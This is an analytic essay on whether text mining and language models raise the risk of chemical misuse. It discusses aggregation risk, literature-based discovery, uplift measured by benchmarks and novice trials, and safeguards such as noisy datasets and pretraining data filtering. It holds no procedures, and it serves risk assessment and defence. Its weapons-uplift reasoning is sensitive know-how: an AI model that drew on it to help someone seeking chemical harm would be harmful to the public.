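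Better tools also require less expertise from their users. RISE hopes to give the Chemicals Agency software that lets staff scan for hazardous chemicals without knowing much about each field of technology, which would help because they can't be experts in everything from toys to printing. The same feature would help an untrained person who wanted to cause harm, although that person would still have to do all the work that comes after the search.

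Removing hazardous chemicals from the searchable text would serve regulators especially poorly, since those are the chemicals they search for. Regulators need nearly complete coverage because one overlooked use can expose millions of people, as happened with receipt paper. Hiding half of the relevant documents could therefore make the tool useless to regulators and still leave enough for someone who wants to cause harm, since that person may need only one usable result.

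## Whether combining public facts creates a new danger

A regulator and a person planning harm could run the same search on the same public documents. The search can't expose a secret, but its result might be more useful to someone planning harm than the separate documents were. This is aggregation risk, the danger that public facts reveal more when collected and connected than each does alone.

### Leaks, information hazards and aggregation

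Aggregation differs from a leak, in which secret material reaches people who were not supposed to have it, as when an employee copies a confidential formula. Better security can prevent leaks but not aggregation, because aggregation involves no secret material.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A weapon design is an information hazard whether a spy leaks it or its inventor publishes it. Combining facts is one way to create such a hazard, even when each fact is harmless on its own.

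Two types of hazard in Bostrom's catalogue come close to aggregation, which the catalogue does not list. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a particularly potent fact that is already public. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task", and pointing out the most effective ways shortens it. An information infrastructure misuse hazard arises when a system works as designed but serves a harmful purpose, as when a worse government inherits a database about citizens. A tool that ranks chemicals by their uses could create both hazards.

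Bostrom's paper offers useful terms, but it is not evidence that text mining is dangerous. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious the hazards it describes are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information.

Aggregation can mean collecting facts or connecting them. A telephone directory collects facts that were already available and makes them easier to find. Connecting facts produces a conclusion not found in any single source. Privacy researchers call this the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), a study of AI research agents, describes the effect as long recognised.

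*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of someone who posts a conference's acceptance email with the name hidden and mentions that it is for a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the website shows the city it was posted from. The conference also publishes a list of accepted papers with their authors and universities. An AI agent that combines these sources can work out much more about the person than any one of them reveals.

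### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The best-known scientific example of connecting public facts is harmless. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical papers. One set reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other effects. The other reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, often have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had published the idea that fish oil might help these patients. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* says Swanson found the connection by reading through titles.

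Swanson used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for connections that can be inferred by combining published findings. If A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C, though the effect of A might be too weak to matter or something else might cancel it. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) say in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* that they aimed to point out connections worth investigating, without claiming to prove them.

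DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) investigated this hypothesis in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*. They randomly gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, without telling patients or doctors which. Swanson quoted their conclusion that fish oil may improve patients' tolerance of cold. The trial was small, and a later study found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's was part of another disease. The example is good evidence that connecting papers can produce a worthwhile hypothesis, but weaker evidence that fish oil helps these patients.

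By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven such examples. One linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen research groups later reported supporting results. Another involved the drug indomethacin, which earlier studies had suggested might protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found indirect evidence that it could worsen patients' thinking, and they alerted neuroscientists. The same kind of search can uncover a danger for people who want to prevent it.

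Such gaps exist because scientists specialise and mostly read papers in their own field. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the literature. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n papers, so doubling the papers from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly quadruples the pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000. The library scholar Patrick Wilson observed in *Public Knowledge, Private Ignorance* (1977) that much of what is publicly known "may be known to no one at all".

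This reasoning is not specific to medicine. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) lists a weapons question among Swanson's later subjects.

### Classifying a compilation of unclassified facts

US secrecy rules recognise a version of aggregation risk. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that is not apparent from the individual items. That association must also meet the ordinary standards for classification, which include a risk of damage to national security that an official can identify or describe. The preceding order had the same rule, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the US Navy told its classifiers to pay more attention to it.

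The rule covers only information that the US government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it, so it gives officials no power over a company that compiles other companies' published patents. The order also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. The rule is a precedent for the idea that a combination can be more sensitive than its parts, but it has little direct bearing on most of the chemical literature.

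Specialists have disagreed about whether a compilation of unclassified facts can warrant classification. Quist argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1992), written under an earlier order, that a mere compilation of such facts should stay unclassified. If releasing each item does no damage, neither does releasing all of them, because any number of zeros adds up to zero. An adversary could also make the same compilation independently. In 1956, a Defense Department committee had described classifying such compilations as an attempt "to do the impossible".

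Adding zeros fails in the fish oil example because the new hypothesis came from the relation between the two sets of papers, and neither set contained a part of it that one could add up. Quist's answer to such cases was that officials must have misjudged at least one of the parts and should classify it. This is sensible advice before release, but too late for a patent that has been public for decades.

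Quist made an exception for compilations that need expert judgement, such as the *Handbook of Chemistry and Physics*. Choosing the reliable figures from many published ones adds information that was not in the sources, and officials could classify the compilation if that information was sensitive. By this test, a list of every chemical in a set of patents adds information if a chemist has checked it and ranked it by usefulness, but not if it is only alphabetical. A software ranking falls in between, since it is more selective than an alphabetical list but no expert has checked it.

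US courts have disagreed about whether unclassified facts can become secret when combined. In a case decided in 1982, a newspaper reporter asked the Army for the readiness ratings of its 168 major combat units. An Army regulation listed the rating of any single unit as unclassified. A trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings, noting that different people could request them one at a time. An appeals court reversed, accepting that the full set could be secret. Quist thought the appeals court had relied mostly on the Army's assurances that it had always treated the ratings as classified.

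It is also hard to say where a harmless collection becomes a sensitive one. Quist cites a puzzle about a country with 500 missile silos, in which the location of one silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 together are secret. Nobody could say whether a list of 23 locations, or of 499, should be secret. Anyone who wanted to restrict collections of chemical data would have the same difficulty.

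### The argument applied to hazardous chemicals

The case for worrying about text mining has four premises:

1. Associations between chemicals and harmful uses are scattered through public text.
2. Scattering makes them costly to find.
3. Automation lowers that cost.
4. The lower cost matters to some people who intend harm.

All four are matters of degree. If automation saves only an hour, for example, the third premise is true but hardly worrying.

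### How scattered the hazards are

Encyclopaedias, safety manuals and lists of regulated substances already collect the best-documented hazards, because people who work near dangerous chemicals need to know about them. Text mining adds almost nothing to what these sources provide. In the explosives studies, the names that appeared most often were mainly ones that specialists had known for decades.

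The premise is more plausible for obscure chemicals and for associations that no single document states. The thermoelectrics study showed that useful associations of this kind exist in materials science, and Swanson and Smalheiser showed the same for medicine. Some serious hazards are probably implicit in the literature too, but these examples don't show whether there are many, and there appears to be no public estimate. An obscure chemical also adds to the danger only if it would suit an attacker better than the familiar ones, and many would not.

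### Whether search cost protects anyone

Indexing a library adds no new facts to it. In *Untangling Text Data Mining*, the computer scientist Marti Hearst similarly argues that finding a document with a search engine is not a discovery, because the document's author must already have known what it contains. On this view, a ranked list of public chemicals can't be more dangerous than the documents it draws on.

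The objection is right about what the library contains, but it ignores how long a reader needs to search it. Suppose a chemist wants the one useful paper about an unusual dye in a collection of 10,000. A chemist who read the papers in random order would get through about 5,000 on average before finding it. At five minutes each, that would take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. If software ranked the paper 100th, the chemist would find it in a little over eight hours. Many people who would abandon the ten-week search would complete the shorter one, even though the library is the same.

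Governments have treated the effort needed to obtain information as a form of protection. Quist writes that one reason to classify scientific data is to make an adversary use its own resources to get it. One guideline from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, set the threshold for a substantial effort at 15 person-years. Quist does not think the principle should extend to compilations that a clerk could make, however long the work took.

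Quist's view depends on who the adversary is, so both sides of the dispute can be right about the adversary they have in mind. Quist held that officials should assume a highly qualified reader who is already familiar with everything unclassified on the subject. A well-staffed foreign intelligence service might come close to that description. An index adds nothing for such a reader, who has already made every connection. A person working alone has read only a tiny part of the literature and may gain a great deal from an index.

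Some recent tests of AI systems also treat the effort of searching as protection. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how language models answer people seeking information, scores an answer as harmful if it substantially narrows the search for a dangerous method, even when the answer is incomplete. This scoring rule shows that its designers take the idea seriously, but it doesn't measure how much protection the search had provided.

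The effort of searching the literature is a crude form of protection. It burdens a regulator looking for hazards as much as a person who wants to exploit them, and it can disappear quickly, because later readers don't have to repeat the search once somebody publishes a good list. Trying to hide the list may not help because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the information is valuable. Similarly, Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, helped make it a bestseller.

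### How much automation lowers the cost

Automated searches for hidden connections produce a lot of noise. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, linked terms that appeared in the same record across 12.9 million medical records, producing a network of 112,805 terms and about 10.9 million links. A few terms, such as "blood", are linked to so many others that almost any term leads to most of the network in two steps. It was therefore easy to find indirect connections but hard to tell which were informative.

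Wren tested whether the network would have led to Swanson's discoveries. When Wren ranked the terms linked to Raynaud's syndrome by how many connections they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. On a more refined score, which gave less weight to connections through very common terms, it came 1,512th. Magnesium came 166th and 458th on the equivalent lists for migraine. An expert reading the Raynaud's list would have needed great patience to reach fish oil, and a beginner would probably not have recognised it as important.

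These ranks look better given how long the lists are. Wren writes that most terms in the database appear on a typical list of indirect connections. If the list for Raynaud's held even half of the 112,805 terms, 1,025th place was in the top 2%. Some of the entries ranked above fish oil may also have been worth studying, since Wren did not treat Swanson's answer as the only correct one.

For a long time, the stronger objection was that a specialist was still needed to recognise meaningful connections. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote in 1996 that this takes a high level of subject expertise, and they designed their software to assist a human reader. Ten years later, Bekhuis reported that developers had tried to automate the whole process but still needed experts to judge the results. The explosives studies relied on experts in the same way.

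Large language models weaken this objection because they can supply some of the interpretation. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) applies Bostrom's idea of information hazards to these models because they can retrieve dangerous knowledge, explain it and apply it to details the user provides. The paper predicts that such hazards will increase as models become more capable.

A model's explanation may be wrong, and the users who most need it are the least able to notice the error. This limits how far a model can replace an expert, particularly on obscure chemicals, where the model has little text to learn from and the user has few sources for checking its answer. The noise objection was strong against the word rankings of 2019. It is much weaker against current models but still applies.

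The privacy studies are the closest evidence that AI agents can connect scattered facts with little human help. But public facts about a person are easier to connect than facts about chemicals, because a name, a city and a date usually mean the same thing wherever they appear. Two chemistry papers may report results under different conditions, so a connection that looks sound in text may fail in practice. There seems to be no public measurement of how much time current models save in finding hazardous associations compared with using a search engine and a reference book, which is a more realistic baseline than reading at random.

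### Who would benefit from a cheaper search

A government weapons laboratory already employs people who know the literature, so easier searching saves it some salaries but changes little else. Someone with no training might save weeks of reading and still be unable to use the results. Easier searching matters most to people between these extremes, who could do the later work but lack the time or knowledge to find a starting point.

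Such people plausibly exist, because many more people have some training in chemistry than have read widely about any one class of hazardous chemicals. Very few of them would want to hurt anyone, and those who did might still choose a familiar method because it has a record of working, unlike an unexpected association in a ranking. There appears to be no good public evidence on how often people who intended harm gave up because the search was too hard, or how often an easier search would have changed the outcome.

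Some of this evidence may be missing because nobody has looked for it, and some because people who looked chose not to publish. A detailed account of which hazards are easy to overlook would create an attention hazard. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small and no evidence that it is large. Even when a capable person saves time on the search, the benefit depends on how much of the whole task the search made up.

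## How much finding a chemical helps someone who intends harm

Someone who finds a suitable chemical still has most of the work ahead. The help they get from the find is called uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to cause harm with a tool than without it.

Uplift is what a chatbot adds to the sources people already have. Nearly everyone has a search engine and many people have a library, so a chatbot that explains a well-known hazard may add less than it would for someone with no sources. Uplift is also easy to misread when it is given only as a ratio. A tool that raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 has doubled it, but 998 out of 1,000 attempts would still fail.

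### A chain of barriers

*Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2023) describes a chain of barriers that a person who intends harm must pass before causing it, each of which takes some expertise or resources. Estimating the chance of passing each barrier would show roughly how much good a safeguard at that point could do. The paper adapts this chain risk model from Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 model of biological risks.

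Someone's chances of causing harm with a chemical they find depend on their knowledge and resources. Campbell and colleagues call ordinary people low-resource actors, because they know little about chemistry or machine learning and can buy only what ordinary shops sell. Moderate-resource actors are committed, reasonably knowledgeable people with some access to laboratory equipment or powerful computers. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. High-resource actors are states and similar organisations, which can recruit experts and work for years. Campbell and colleagues aim their safeguards at low- and moderate-resource actors, since a state could rebuild a withheld dataset.

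Campbell and colleagues were concerned with the design of new molecules, after a 2022 experiment in which drug-discovery software proposed toxic ones. Their remedy is to add errors to the sensitive parts of chemical datasets. The chain of barriers applies equally to finding known chemicals in text, because that also helps mainly with an early barrier. The paper gives no figures for the chances, so those in this example are invented.

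Suppose a person must pass four barriers, the first of which is finding a suitable chemical. If the barriers are independent, the chance of passing all four is the product of the chances of passing each one.

| Situation | Chances at the four barriers | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Better search | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.0018 |
| Search that always succeeds | 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.002 |
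| Better search, plus help with two later barriers | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.0072 |

Better search nearly doubles the total, but even a perfect search can't do more than double it, because the person already had an even chance of finding something. For someone who starts with a 0.95 chance, a perfect search raises the total only from 0.0019 to 0.002.

The first number in the chain is the chance of finding any chemical that would serve the purpose. That chance is seldom low, because reference works already list the familiar hazards, so a tool that makes an obscure chemical many times easier to find may barely change it.

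Multiplying the chances of passing each barrier works only if the barriers are independent, and real ones are not. Suppose 10 people in 100 have the skill to pass two barriers every time, and the other 90 never pass either. The average chance of passing each barrier is 0.1, so multiplying gives 1 person in 100 who would pass both, when the true number is 10. A calculation from averages can therefore badly understate the risk from a small skilled group. The choice of chemical also changes how hard the later barriers are, so better search could indirectly make them easier or harder to pass.

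The simple product also leaves out repeated attempts. A person with a 0.1 chance of passing a barrier on each try has about a 0.41 chance of passing it at least once in five independent tries. A tool that only saves time could raise the person's chances by allowing more tries, though each failure may use up materials, cause an injury or attract attention.

In the last row of the table, which matters most for judging current AI, modest help at three barriers raises the total about sevenfold, far more than a perfect search could. A tool that only ranks chemical names can't give that kind of help, but one that also explains, plans and troubleshoots might.

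### What general language models changed

The embedding tools in the explosives studies needed so much preparation and expertise that a person able to use them could often have searched the literature in other ways. Using a general language model takes much less of both, because the developer has already collected the text and the user can ask questions in plain words.

Unlike a word ranking, which gives only a chemical's name, a language model may draw on many sources in one answer, and the user can then ask it about the remaining steps.

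These answers mostly contain information that was already on the internet, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to produce. The models give novices a faster way to find that information and relate it to their own situation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that four widely used chatbots could combine existing information into feasible attack plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

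Chat interfaces are also making specialised software easier to use, including programs for designing molecules that once required training. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much difference this makes, particularly on how the effect differs between novices and people with some expertise.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

The most common evidence about language models and chemical weapons comes from written tests. A standard one is WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 408 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. Experts wrote the questions to cover background knowledge and isolated components of a harmful project, and left out anything they considered too sensitive to publish.

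In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), the best of 18 models scored 79.4%, compared with 43.3% for human experts. Even the weakest model, a small one by the standards of the time, scored 53.2%.

The human figure for WMDP-Chem is less reliable than it looks because it comes from two people who answered without reference materials. Chemistry is broad, and a specialist in one area may know little about another without looking it up. Someone planning harm could look things up, so it would be more useful to compare a person using a language model with the same person using a search engine, which WMDP-Chem doesn't do.

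Later scores fall in much the same range. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) gives results for three Amazon models and describes the newest as typical of frontier models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a coding model with three others. The most recent scores are in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), including 62.4% for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

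| Source | Date | Lowest and highest WMDP-Chem scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | July 2025 | 53.2% to 79.4% |
| *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model* | January 2026 | 63% to 71% |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | May 2026 | 64.6% to 76.5% |
| Reflection AI | November 2026 | 58.6% to 78.2% |

The four sources tested different models and did not all score them in the same way, so their results don't show that models stopped learning chemistry in 2025. Shanghai AI Lab let models write out an answer, and some of them reasoned at length first. Reflection AI measured which of the four answer letters the model rated most probable, which gave it no chance to reason. Small differences within a single table also mean little. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives margins of error of more than four percentage points either way, and half a point on this test is about two questions.

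Shanghai AI Lab concluded that hazardous chemical knowledge could be readily accessible through current models, "effectively lowering barriers" for people who want to misuse it. Reflection AI was more cautious and said that a high score does not by itself demonstrate an ability to help with chemical weapons. Reflection AI is right about what the test measures. A multiple-choice question states the problem and includes the correct answer among the options, while a person with a real project has to work out which questions to ask. Still, the scores show that the models do not lack the background knowledge.

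That knowledge is also uneven. On a different set of 675 questions about toxicity and chemical safety, Shanghai AI Lab's best model scored only 47.7%, and some of the errors could endanger the user before anyone else.

Reflection AI rated Beam's chemical-weapons risk as "Limited", partly because its knowledge was comparable to that of other open-weight models. Comparing models this way is reasonable for estimating the risk a new model adds, but it doesn't measure how much language models in general help someone who intends harm. If each developer compares its new model only with the ones already available, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any developer reporting a significant change.

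### Expert assessments

Bengio and colleagues accept that language models can provide detailed information relevant to chemical weapons and lower the expertise a person needs, but they are much less certain how this affects the actual risk. Some experts they cite argue that the difficulty of obtaining equipment and regulated materials, and of carrying out complex procedures, would still stop most novices. Specialists also disagree about whether the models mainly make skilled people more efficient or enable new people to cause harm.

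There is particularly little evidence on chemistry. Researchers have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones, and developers withhold some sensitive results. Asking study participants to make a real chemical weapon could also break national laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as asking people to make a medicine, and have to judge how well the results would apply to weapons.

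Several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The companies described these decisions as precautions taken because the evidence was inconclusive, though people sometimes cite them as proof that the models do provide such help. Most of the testing concerned biology.

Experts can misjudge how much AI helps people in practice, as a large biology trial in 2025 showed. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants using only the internet would finish the trial's main tasks, compared with 27% of those who also had language models. Far fewer in both groups did, and the group with language models did slightly worse than the internet-only group.

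### Trials with novices

That trial comes closest to directly measuring uplift in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that modelled a dual-use biological procedure. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

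Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In growing human cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A pooled analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable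 than the main comparison.

People with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without them, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. The models often suggested incorrect materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how a procedure should look.

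Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with similar models when the work was done entirely on a computer. Their 57 participants answered hard biology questions and solved design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Language models raised accuracy a little more than threefold, from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group.

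The models made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper at the start. Participants scored 0.58 on average without language models and 0.53 with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper removed much of the models' advantage because participants no longer had to search for it. If they are right, much of the uplift on that kind of task comes from finding the right source, which is also what text mining is for. The result needs repeating, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that set and some models refused to answer.

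The participants were also overconfident. When people with language models said they were completely certain of an answer, they scored only about 0.45 on average. In a laboratory, a confident mistake can waste weeks of work or hurt someone. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people may get more out of the same models as they learn to use them better.

Reflection AI ran a smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous biology project. Ten used Beam and ten used another open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the others. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift in biology. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had too few participants and no group using only a search engine. It suggests that most untrained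 people would struggle to produce even a usable plan in five hours.

### Why the biology trial may not transfer

Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring, but it may not apply directly to hazardous chemicals. Growing living cells and carrying out chemical reactions require different manual skills, and the trial did not test which are easier to learn from a language model. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not measure barriers that arise before anyone starts work.

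So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Finding no difference is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

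The trial also tested novices, but people with some training in chemistry may be a greater concern because they could ask better questions, reject more wrong answers and do more of the practical work. Zhang and colleagues also recruited biology novices, so neither trial measured uplift for people with relevant training.

### A case in Las Vegas

Evidence from real attacks is scarce and hard to interpret. *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, reports that investigation logs showed the attacker behind a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT for guidance on explosives. The logs do not establish that ChatGPT's answers helped the attacker, which depends on whether they were correct, whether the attacker acted on them, and whether an ordinary search would have led to the same result. Still,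 cases like this show that people who intend harm do use chatbots, so misuse is not purely hypothetical.

### Practical skill and materials

Many specialists think that the need for practical skill and materials protects the public more than a lack of information does. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, a review by chemists in Germany, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) argue that language models currently amplify existing dangers more than they create new ones. They add that the need for equipment, controlled ingredients and hands-on experience limits what most people could do with a model's advice. They cite an OpenAI study of biological threats, which found that a lack of laboratory access and expertise limited people more than a lack of information did.

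Part of that experience is tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words and usually learn by doing. Some of it is never published. Alampara and colleagues give the example of seasonal changes in a laboratory's conditions, which can affect an experiment but which chemists tend to mention only in private. Neither word embeddings nor language models can get this unwritten knowledge directly from patents and papers, though a model may sometimes infer it.

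Hong and colleagues' trial fits this view in one respect, because most participants had plenty of information but couldn't turn it into a finished result. Participants had a well-stocked laboratory, eight weeks and, in half the cases, the best language models available, yet about 94% failed to complete the core tasks.

But the trial also shows that tacit knowledge can be a lower barrier than experts assume. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. More than half of the group without language models succeeded using only the internet.

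Language models are also getting better at giving the kind of advice a mentor gives. Bengio and colleagues cite a written test in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Models can now examine photographs and video, so a user can show a problem without knowing the technical words for it. Alampara and colleagues report that OpenAI found modest improvements in troubleshooting and tacit knowledge in one of its research systems, though it remained below expert level. They caution that even a small reduction in the skill required could help someone already determined and reasonably capable.

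Lack of materials is a more convincing barrier than lack of skill, because advice can partly replace experience but can't replace a physical ingredient or a piece of equipment. Controls on ingredients and equipment also work the same way whether a person learned about a chemical from a patent, a textbook or a chatbot. Alampara and colleagues note that one test found ways around these controls, but better language models don't weaken them as directly as they reduce the need for expertise.

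If other tools keep lowering the skill barrier, finding a chemical will matter more than it does now, even to people who can do almost nothing with a ranked list today. In the invented example, better search raised the total chance by 0.0008. If the chances of getting past each of the three later barriers doubled, the same improvement in search would raise it by 0.0064, eight times as much. It is therefore risky to assume that a single assessment of a search tool will stay accurate.

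Researchers could measure how much a language model helps trained chemists without involving a weapon. They could ask the chemists to make an unfamiliar but harmless product, and compare those who have a language model with those who have only a search engine.

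## Safeguards in datasets, models and access

Developers and governments have to choose safeguards without a precise figure for uplift. Campbell and colleagues sort the technical options by where they act. Data-level safeguards change the training data, model-level safeguards change the model, and inference-level safeguards check requests and answers during use. Controls outside the software limit who can use a system or buy an ingredient.

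Whom a safeguard can stop depends largely on where it is applied. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check every request, but it can't check requests to an open-weight model that users run themselves. A change to the training data affects every copy, but the developer has to make it before training, which is expensive to repeat. None of the technical safeguards changes the original patents and papers, which anyone can still read or search with older software.

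### Adding errors to chemical data

The simplest data-level safeguard is to omit hazardous chemicals from a dataset before sharing it. A model trained on the remaining chemicals may still predict a hazard correctly by extending the patterns it has learned. Campbell and colleagues therefore propose selective noise, which means keeping all the records but adding random errors only to the sensitive ones.

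The aim is for a model trained on the altered data to make much larger errors on sensitive chemicals than on others:

E[(f̂(x) − y)² | s = 1] ≫ E[(f̂(x) − y)² | s = 0]

Here x is a description of a molecule, y is its measured property and f̂(x) is the model's prediction of y. The label s is 1 for molecules in the sensitive region, such as those above a certain toxicity, and 0 for the rest. E is the expected value, or average, and ≫ means "much greater than". If every prediction were off by 3 units in the sensitive region and by 0.5 elsewhere, the two sides would be 9 and 0.25.

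The owner can add errors to the measured values, to the descriptions of the molecules, or to both. The choice matters because the expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true value, and variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. Suppose the true value is 4, and three models trained on different samples predict 2, 4 and 6. Their average is correct, so the mean squared error of about 2.7 is all variance. If they predict 1, 2 and 3 instead, the average is 2, so squared bias contributes 4 to the error and variance about 0.7. Campbell and colleagues expected errors in the measured values to increase only variance, and errors in the descriptions to increase both bias and variance.

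The tests used three types of model. The first, a simple curve fitted to 25 points, behaved as expected. The second was a small neural network trained on artificial data. Errors in the descriptions reduced the accuracy of its predictions in the sensitive region more than omission did.

The third was a network that treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. It learned from real measurements to predict how strongly a molecule prefers an oily liquid to water. Noise in the measured values made little difference to this network in most cases. Noise in the descriptions worked about as well as omission, which generally did well. Noise has the advantage that the owner can adjust how much to add, which omission doesn't allow. Omission also made the fitted curve less reliable outside the sensitive region.

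Campbell and colleagues used a preference for oil over water, which is not itself a hazard, as a stand-in for a hazardous property. They tested property prediction, not text mining, and did not test predictions of toxicity or explosiveness. Any benefit for patents is therefore an inference, and a doubtful one, because adding noise to text changes the content of the documents. A patent office can't falsify its own records, though a company could alter the copies it uses for training.

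In the nearest test on text, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on documents containing deliberately false information about biological threats. This was not clearly better than removing the true documents. It often raised the models' scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, possibly because the false documents still made the models familiar with the subject.

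Adding selective noise to a shared dataset could hinder a moderately skilled person who trains a model on it. It would not stop a state that can make its own measurements, or anyone who already has the original data. Its main drawback is that it degrades the data people need to avoid hazards, such as the toxicity data a chemist uses to rule out drug candidates.

### Removing hazardous text from training data

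Developers of language models can filter hazardous documents out of their training data. A classifier scores each document, and the developer discards those rated too hazardous. Some open training collections include the text of public patents, so a filter could in principle remove patents on dangerous chemicals.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic in filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on unfiltered text and the other on the same amount of filtered text. Filtering lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the advantage over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Scores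 for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly.

However, the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge, and filtering removed a third of its small advantage. In the same year, the best model that Shanghai AI Lab tested scored 79.4% on the chemistry part of the same benchmark. The filtering result doesn't show how much a model like that would lose through filtering.

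The experiment also showed that choosing a filter is hard. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much computing power to run on the whole collection. When Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on documents flagged by a less demanding classifier, the trained model's hazardous knowledge increased slightly. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. Filtering too aggressively mainly reduced the model's ordinary knowledge of chemistry and biology.

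O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, got stronger results on biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Their filter flagged documents using a list of terms and could then pass them to a classifier. The strictest version used the list alone and removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. Adding the classifier in the final stage cut that stage's share to 4.96%, because the classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the list alone would have removed. Running it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

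The test also had to be made harder, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology questions, far better than guessing. The filtered models did no better than chance on a stricter version that did not let them compare the answers side by side. Filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects.

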